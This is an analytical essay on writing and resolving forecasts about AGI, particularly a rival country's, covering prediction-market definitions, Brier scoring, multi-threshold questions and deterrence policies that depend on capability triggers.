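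Finally, readers can check whether an assessor still reports the old measure. When it gives both the old and new results, they can see how much of the change in the date comes from the new definition. Researchers still use the Turing test, for instance. *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026) reports 72,191 such tests on six tasks, comparing 37 AI systems with 636 people. OpenAI set a worse example when it left its own test, GDPval, out of Astra's launch materials. It may have had a good reason, but readers couldn't tell whether Astra had improved on a measure the company had chosen itself.

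## Writing and resolving forecasts about a rival's AI

Forecasters can prevent many arguments about shifting criteria by writing down in advance exactly what would make a forecast right. Decision analysts check such wording with the clairvoyance test, which goes back to Ronald Howard of Stanford University. They imagine a clairvoyant who knows every future fact but not what the questioner had in mind. A question passes if the clairvoyant could answer it without asking what it means.

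### Asking the clairvoyant

"The USSR tests a bomb by 1950" passes the clairvoyant test, or very nearly. The clairvoyant sees a large atomic explosion in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949 and answers yes. "By 1950" could mean before the start of that year or before its end, and the question sets no minimum size for the explosion, but neither gap matters for the test that took place. If the first Soviet test had been a half-kiloton fizzle in June 1950, the clairvoyant would have had to ask about both. A loosely worded question can therefore still resolve clearly if the outcome is far from any cutoff people might choose.

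"China reaches AGI by 2028" fails the clairvoyant test. A clairvoyant who knows every score that every model will ever get, and every job that AI will take over, would still have to ask which definition of AGI to use. They would also have to ask whether "China" includes a Chinese company that trains its model in Malaysia, and whether a model arrives when its training ends, when staff start using it or when the public can. One sentence would be enough to settle each of the last two questions. Defining AGI would take pages, and people who preferred another definition would say the forecast was no longer about AGI.

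A question can pass the clairvoyance test even if nobody could resolve it. "Israel assembles a nuclear device by the end of 1967" is clear enough, but historians still disagree about the answer. "A Chinese laboratory has an unreleased model that scores 90% on this test" has the same problem. Questions about a rival therefore also need to be resolvable with evidence that outsiders can expect to get.

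Anthropic's threshold for faster research compares the company's progress with what it would expect without significant help from AI. Even a clairvoyant who had read every Anthropic document, past and future, would have to estimate that baseline, because seeing the future doesn't reveal what would have happened without the AI.

### Metaculus's two questions about AGI

Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, has two well-known questions meant to replace the word AGI with things people can check. Users forecast when someone will devise, test and publicly announce a "weakly general" AI system and a "general" one. Each question has four criteria, and a single system has to meet all of them.

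| Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|
| Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, against judges trying to catch it out |
| Score 90% on Winograd schemas | Average 90% on a set of exams in 57 subjects, with at least 75% in each |
| Match the top quarter of students on SAT mathematics, working from images of the pages | Solve 90% of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
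| Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model car from written instructions |

Winograd schemas are sentences in which a reader needs common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. In "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", "it" has to be the trophy.

The single-system rule excludes a bundle of specialist programs, one for each task. The system has to be integrated enough to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, for example, or to describe what it is doing in the game. The rule was a sensible precaution in 2020, when programs that played Atari games couldn't describe what they were doing. It is harder to apply to a model that writes its own game-playing program and then runs it. GPT-6 Astra's two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 raised a similar question about where a model ends and the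 software around it begins.

Blockchain News reports that Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, said in February 2026 that only the Atari criterion remained. He may be overstating the progress. Nobody has held the Loebner contest since 2019, so someone has to judge whether a model would have won it. The SAT criterion requires that the training data include fewer than ten SAT papers, and a model trained on much of the internet has probably seen more. Developers rarely publish what they train on, so outsiders can't check.

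In July 2026 Metaculus had still not resolved the question about weakly general AI, and the median forecast had moved from 23 June 2028 earlier in the year to 3 September 2027. If Mollick is right, much of what these forecasters were estimating was when somebody would get a leading model to play a 1984 video game and report the result, which no company has much commercial reason to do. The Atari criterion is still reasonable, because a person can learn an unfamiliar game in an afternoon, and many critics say current models lack the ability to learn that quickly.

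The median for general AI was 8 November 2030, more than three years later. The model car probably explains much of the difference, because a system could do all office work and still be unable to assemble one. The other criteria are mostly short tasks, so a system could also meet them and be unable to run a project for a month. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* raises this concern. In April 2026 a handful of traders put the chance at 76% that the first system to meet Metaculus's criteria would not deserve the name AGI. The question's creator will resolve it by judging whether calling the system AGI feels absurd.

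Other forecasts depend on these dates. Metaculus also asks what share of Americans will have jobs "five years after AGI", and in July the median was 39.7%. That question would resolve in September 2032 if the five years began at the median date above for weakly general AI, or in November 2035 if they began at the median date for general AI. The question closest to a race between rivals, who will develop AGI first, had only 98 forecasters, compared with about 1,900 for the date of general AI.

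### A creator who deleted the account

On Manifold, users write their own questions, bet play money on the answers and usually resolve the questions themselves. A user called RemNi set up a series of markets, including *Will we get AGI before 2026?*, on whether AGI would arrive before each year from 2025 to 2048, and then deleted the account. RemNi had defined AGI as a system that can do any intellectual task a person can, and that can "learn quickly, and learn from experience".

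By November 2025, traders gave AGI a 1.1% chance of arriving before 2026, so the definition hardly mattered for that market, but the later markets use the same wording. A moderator suggested resolving all of the markets in line with another Manifold market, on when an AI will pass a long Turing test with expert judges. That market's criteria were "still in draft form" and referred readers to a Metaculus question and a bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor for details.

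Many traders objected. One had bet on NO because a Turing test seemed a poor standard. Another pointed out that AI companies train their models not to deceive people, so a test that requires deception would date AGI a year or two late. Several preferred the standard of a "drop-in remote worker", an AI that a company could use in place of someone working from home. A trader called Dulaman replied that such a worker could replace a programmer without being able to learn from experience, so it would fall short of what RemNi had written. The moderator thought everyone agreed that AGI would have to pass a long, adversarial Turing test. One trader disagreed, expecting many humans to fail it if the judges suspected them of being machines.

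The moderator had also bet heavily on NO, and said so. The remote-worker definition seemed harder to satisfy and would have favoured those bets, so the moderator leaned towards the Turing test to avoid looking biased. The moderator's bets could therefore influence the choice of definition in either direction. Cancelling the markets would have avoided the choice, but one trader objected that this would take back profits people had already made.

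None of these people seems to have acted in bad faith. They read the same paragraph, bet on it and later found out that they had been betting on different things. On another Manifold market, *Will OpenAI hint at ... or claim to have AGI*, a trader asked who would resolve the market if its creator deleted their account too.

### Did anyone announce AGI in September 2026?

Some markets avoid defining AGI by asking whether a company will announce it. The American exchange Kalshi, where people bet real money, has a market on whether any company will do so. According to Octagon AI, which analyses prediction markets, the company must officially announce, in "specific, explicit phrasing", that it has achieved AGI, as reported by approved news sources or filings with the American financial regulator. In April 2026 traders put the chance of this happening before October at 19%, and before 2027 at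 28%.

On 3 September, Greg Brockman welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". Under the terms Octagon AI gives, this probably shouldn't count, because he made no formal declaration when a reporter asked about one. Fried also quotes him as saying of AGI's arrival, "I think it might be about this model", which would be hard to call explicit.

Resolvers could still have reached different answers depending on which press report they relied on. The summary above Constantin's article in The Next Web says that OpenAI's president "says Astra qualifies as AGI", while Fried's account of the same briefing is more careful. Jensen Huang's "AGI has arrived" was explicit enough, but he did not say that Nvidia had achieved it.

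Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* lists a narrower market on whether OpenAI will announce that it has attained AGI, with the outcome "verified from OpenAI". Traders gave this a 15% chance of happening before 2027. The question should be easy to resolve because someone can ask the company, as a reporter has already done. But OpenAI decides the outcome. If its lawyers advise it never to use the term "AGI", the answer stays no whatever its models can do. The Kalshi question has a different weakness, since a struggling start-up that wanted publicity could make the answer yes.

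Announcement markets are most useful to people who care about the announcement itself, such as an investor who may well want to know whether OpenAI will claim AGI this year. An intelligence agency watching a foreign laboratory can't treat the 28% as the chance that AGI will exist. A rival that wanted to hide its progress would announce nothing, just as the Soviet Union did not announce its first atomic test.

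### How the definition changes a forecaster's score

Forecasters call the squared gap between a probability and the outcome the Brier score, and lower is better. Someone who gave a 70% chance that China would reach AGI by 2028 scores

(1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if the answer is yes

(0 − 0.7)² = 0.49 if the answer is no

If the answer depends on the definition, the choice of definition can change a 70% forecast's Brier score (lower is better) from 0.09 to 0.49, a difference of 0.40. Someone who says 50% to everything always scores 0.25. A skilled forecaster who says 70% about events that happen 70% of the time averages 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Skill therefore improves the score by 0.04 a question, so it takes ten clear questions to make up for one wrong resolution.

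Questions about AGI also tend to go wrong together, because they depend on the same definition. Suppose a lenient definition puts AGI's arrival in mid-2027 and a strict one puts it in mid-2031. In a series like RemNi's, the markets for "before 2028", "before 2029", "before 2030" and "before 2031" would all resolve yes under the lenient definition and no under the strict one. For someone who had said 70% on all four, the choice of definition would change the total score by 1.6 points, as much as a skilled forecaster would gain through skill on 40 clear questions.

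Vague questions distort the forecasts too, because people have to guess how someone will resolve them:

chance of yes = (chance of lenient reading × chance of arrival under it) + (chance of strict reading × chance of arrival under it)

Suppose two analysts agree about the technology. Both give a 90% chance that China will meet the lenient definition by 2028 and a 10% chance that it will meet the strict one. The first analyst gives an 80% chance that the question will be resolved under the lenient definition, and so forecasts 74%. The second gives only a 20% chance of that, and so forecasts 26%. The forecasts differ only because the analysts expect different definitions to be used, but anyone comparing the two numbers would think they disagreed about China.

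Careful graders have the same trouble with predictions in ordinary prose. *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* grades a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, including a claim about whether advanced AI would stay in the hands of a few companies. The claim was still true if read narrowly to mean that the very best models would stay proprietary. The grader marked it down under a broader reading, because the essay's policy advice depended on that reading, and invited readers to argue. This is a reasonable way to grade an argument, but the score depends on the grader's interpretation of what Aschenbrenner meant.

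### Forecasts that needed no interpretation

Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) scored 18 months of AI forecasts, many of which were easier to resolve because they were about numbers. Todd had predicted that the best score on the mathematics test FrontierMath would reach 32% by the end of 2026. Models reached 94% by September. FrontierMath has several tiers, so a careful question should name one, but Astra did so well even on the hardest tier that 32% was clearly too low for any of them.

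Superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments, had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, they had reached $100 billion by July. Revenue is a slightly less exact measure than a test score. "Annualised" usually means a recent month multiplied by twelve, and a company can count a sale in full or only the part it keeps after paying a partner. Counting differently might have removed the extra $10 billion in July, but with sales still growing, it would have been much less likely to bring the December total down to the forecast.

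Todd concluded that almost everyone had expected too little from AI, with superforecasters and the public furthest off. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. He could rank these groups because he could measure each one's error. If they had forecast only the arrival of AGI, Brockman might have graded the optimists as right, and Siegler, who calls AGI a marketing term, might have refused to grade anyone.

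Traders were also very sure that models would pass such thresholds. In June 2026 Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* gave a 99% chance that a model would score at least 80% on FrontierMath's first three tiers by the end of the year, and 96% that METR's time horizon would exceed 20 hours. METR warns that such long readings are unreliable, but the question can still be resolved if everyone takes it to be about the number METR publishes.

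### Better questions and what they cost

When forecasters are asked about several thresholds, the judgment of who was right doesn't depend on any one of them. For example, if two forecasters give the chance that a rival's model will pass 70, 80 and 90 on a test by a certain date, and it scores 84, their forecasts can be compared at all three thresholds.

| Threshold | First forecaster | Second forecaster | Passed? | First forecaster's Brier score | Second forecaster's Brier score |
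|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 90% | 60% | yes | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| 80 | 60% | 30% | yes | 0.16 | 0.49 |
| 90 | 20% | 10% | no | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Total | | | | 0.21 | 0.66 |

The second forecaster would have scored better if the only question had been about 90, but the first was clearly better over all three thresholds. Statisticians extend this to every threshold with the continuous ranked probability score, which adds up the Brier scores along the whole scale, so nobody has to choose a threshold. But it works only along one scale, so it doesn't measure how many points of coding make up for a lack of robotics. Each extra question also takes forecasters' time.

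A forecast of a curve has the same advantage and is easier to use. Suppose an analyst expects a rival's best score on a test to be 70 at the end of 2026, 82 at the end of 2027 and 94 at the end of 2028, rising steadily in between. A reader who cares about a score of 80 can read off the end of October 2027, and one who cares about 90 can read off the end of August 2028. If the score at the end of 2027 turns out to be 76, both readers can see that the forecast was 6 points too high. However, the analyst has to trust that the test will stay useful for the whole period, and AI tests have tended to stop being useful sooner than that.

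A fixed set of tasks keeps a forecasting question from changing after people have bet on it. *Will the ARC AGI Grand Prize be claimed before January 2027?* relies on a private set. To win, an open-source system must score at least 85% on these tasks in a contest that allows about 42 cents of computing per task. The question resolves according to whether the ARC Prize Foundation awards any of the money, and traders at one point put the chance at 55%. Yet in July 2026, forecasters on Metaculus expected the year's best score on the same benchmark, ARC-AGI-2, to be about 96.5%. A system can score high enough without being open or cheap enough to win, so the prize could be awarded long after a system first reaches that score.

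Keeping tasks private is harder when the model belongs to a rival. An American agency can run private tasks on its own computers if a Chinese company publishes the model's weights. But if the company offers the model only through its own servers, the agency has to send it the questions. The company could then keep them and train on them, so the agency couldn't fully trust later results on those tasks.

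Forecasters have much less to argue about when a question names who will decide the outcome. Kalshi's terms for one contract could almost serve as a question about a rival, because the exchange can limit it to models "from (or not from) a given country" and set any rating from 0 to 10,000 as the threshold. In a related contract, Kalshi names LMSys, the group behind a popular leaderboard, as the source, and ignores any revision made after the contract expires. A forecast such as "A model from China has a rating of at least 1,600 on this leaderboard on 31 December 2028" would need very little interpretation.

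The leaderboard's ratings come from people who compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Under the usual formula, a model rated 100 points above another should win 64% of the votes. But voters may prefer a friendlier answer to a more accurate one, and the ratings don't measure whether a model can do a week's work alone. Ignoring later revisions can also lock in an outdated figure. A contract on GPT-5's time horizon that expired in December 2025 would have kept METR's old figure, which METR raised by more than half the next month. Adjudicators can also disappear, as the Loebner contest and RemNi did, so a question that runs for years should name a replacement.

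Observable effects, such as revenue, exports or jobs, are harder to fake than a test score, and outsiders can measure them without access to the model. But they appear late and can have causes other than better AI. If Chinese companies started selling much more AI abroad in 2028, their models might have become better or cheaper, or American companies might have raised their prices.

### "China reaches AGI by 2028" as five questions

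The five questions below use most of these remedies. The answer to each is the first date, if any, before 1 January 2029 on which a specified event happens. A model counts as Chinese if its developer is headquartered in mainland China, wherever the model was trained. For the three questions that require testing a model, the date is the day the developer released it, and the adjudicator has until the end of June 2029 to publish a result.

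| What has to happen | Who decides | Idea of AGI it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese model has an 80% time horizon of at least 40 hours | METR, by its central estimate | long work without supervision |
| A Chinese model breaks into 8 of 10 sealed test networks with no human help after the start | the UK's AI Security Institute | a threat to other countries |
| Clients accept a Chinese model's work as often as professionals' on 200 remote jobs chosen in advance, without knowing who did which | a research group named in the question | the drop-in remote worker |
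| A company based in China states in a stock-exchange filing that it has achieved AGI | the text of the filing | public recognition |
| China's output per worker grows by at least 10% in a calendar year | China's National Bureau of Statistics | impact on the economy |

These questions still need details. METR and the British institute would have to agree to run the tests, and someone would have to pay for the 200 jobs. The question about filings should also specify which Chinese wording counts, because the usual term for AGI, 通用人工智能, can also mean "general-purpose AI", which many companies already sell. The last question can date an arrival only to the year, and the government that reports the growth rate has reasons to want a high one. A growth rate of 10% would be about double what China has reported recently, but an economic boom could produce part of that without AI.

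The answers might well differ. A Chinese model could meet the time-horizon and hacking conditions in 2027 but fall short on the remote jobs through 2028, while no company made any announcement. Two people could still argue about whether China had reached AGI, but they would be working from the same dates and arguing about which abilities matter most. A general worried about cyberattacks could use the second row and ignore the fifth.

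The biggest gap in the set is a model that its developer never releases. If a Chinese company kept its best system for its own research, all five answers could be no even though the development that worried the forecaster had already happened. Adding "or has an unreleased model that could" would let the clairvoyant resolve the questions, but anyone else would need an informant. The five questions also leave out physical work, and they cover only dangers that someone thought of in 2026, so they would miss a new ability that mattered more than any of those.

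### Policies that need a trigger

A forecaster who words a question badly loses some points. A bad definition could do much more harm in policy, because some proposals would have governments act when a rival gets close to a certain kind of AI.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) is the best-known example. Dan Hendrycks also led the work on the 100-point definition of AGI, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI at the time. They expect that if one country makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals will sabotage the project, first with spying and covert cyberattacks and in the extreme by bombing data centres. They argue that no country will make such a bid if every country knows this. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

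In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold objects that countries can't see each other's progress well enough for deterrence to work. They can count chips and watch data centres being built, but these are poor signs of what a model can do. A country might miss a breakthrough, or attack over one that never happened. The objection seems right about the capability itself. Even with Anthropic's cooperation, METR could only place the company's speed-up within a wide range.

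Defenders of the idea can reply that governments are never certain and only need enough evidence to act. Suppose a government thinks that failing to stop a real bid for dominance would be nine times as bad as attacking a harmless project. It should then attack once the chance that the bid is real passes 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10%. But using a threshold makes the definition of a real bid matter more. Given the same stolen documents, an analyst who defines it as an AI that does most research by itself might put the chance at 30% and recommend an attack, while an analyst who defines it as an AI that needs no people at all might put the chance at 3% and recommend against one.

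The rival also has to know what would provoke an attack in order to avoid it. A visible trigger, such as a data centre above a certain size or a refusal to let inspectors in, is much easier for both sides to recognise than an advance in research. But it would also apply to some harmless projects and miss a dangerous one that needed less computing than expected. If a government announced the exact size, the rival would probably build many data centres just below it.

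Sabotage also makes it harder to learn from mistakes. The CIA's analysts learned that their estimate of mid-1953 for the first Soviet bomb was wrong when the Soviet Union tested one in 1949. If American agents had wrecked the Soviet reactor in 1948, that estimate might have looked sound. A government that stops a rival's AI project may never find out whether it was months or years from success.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, sets its trigger earlier. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with listed "precursor" traits. The sponsors had good reason to add the traits, because a law that applied only once superintelligence existed would probably come too late. But it is difficult to set the threshold for these traits high enough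 to exclude existing systems. *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), published in the magazine Reason, objects that the bill would make those systems illegal.

In November Casar named a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, as a priority for the next Congress. A narrower ban isn't necessarily easier to apply. Google DeepMind's chief credits recursive self-improvement with some of the company's recent gains, yet DeepMind reported no significant speed-up. Congress would have to say whether the law covers AI that helps with research, AI that makes research faster, or only AI that does research without people. American regulators could demand a company's records to find out which of these was happening, but they couldn't demand them from a laboratory in China unless Beijing had agreed to inspections.
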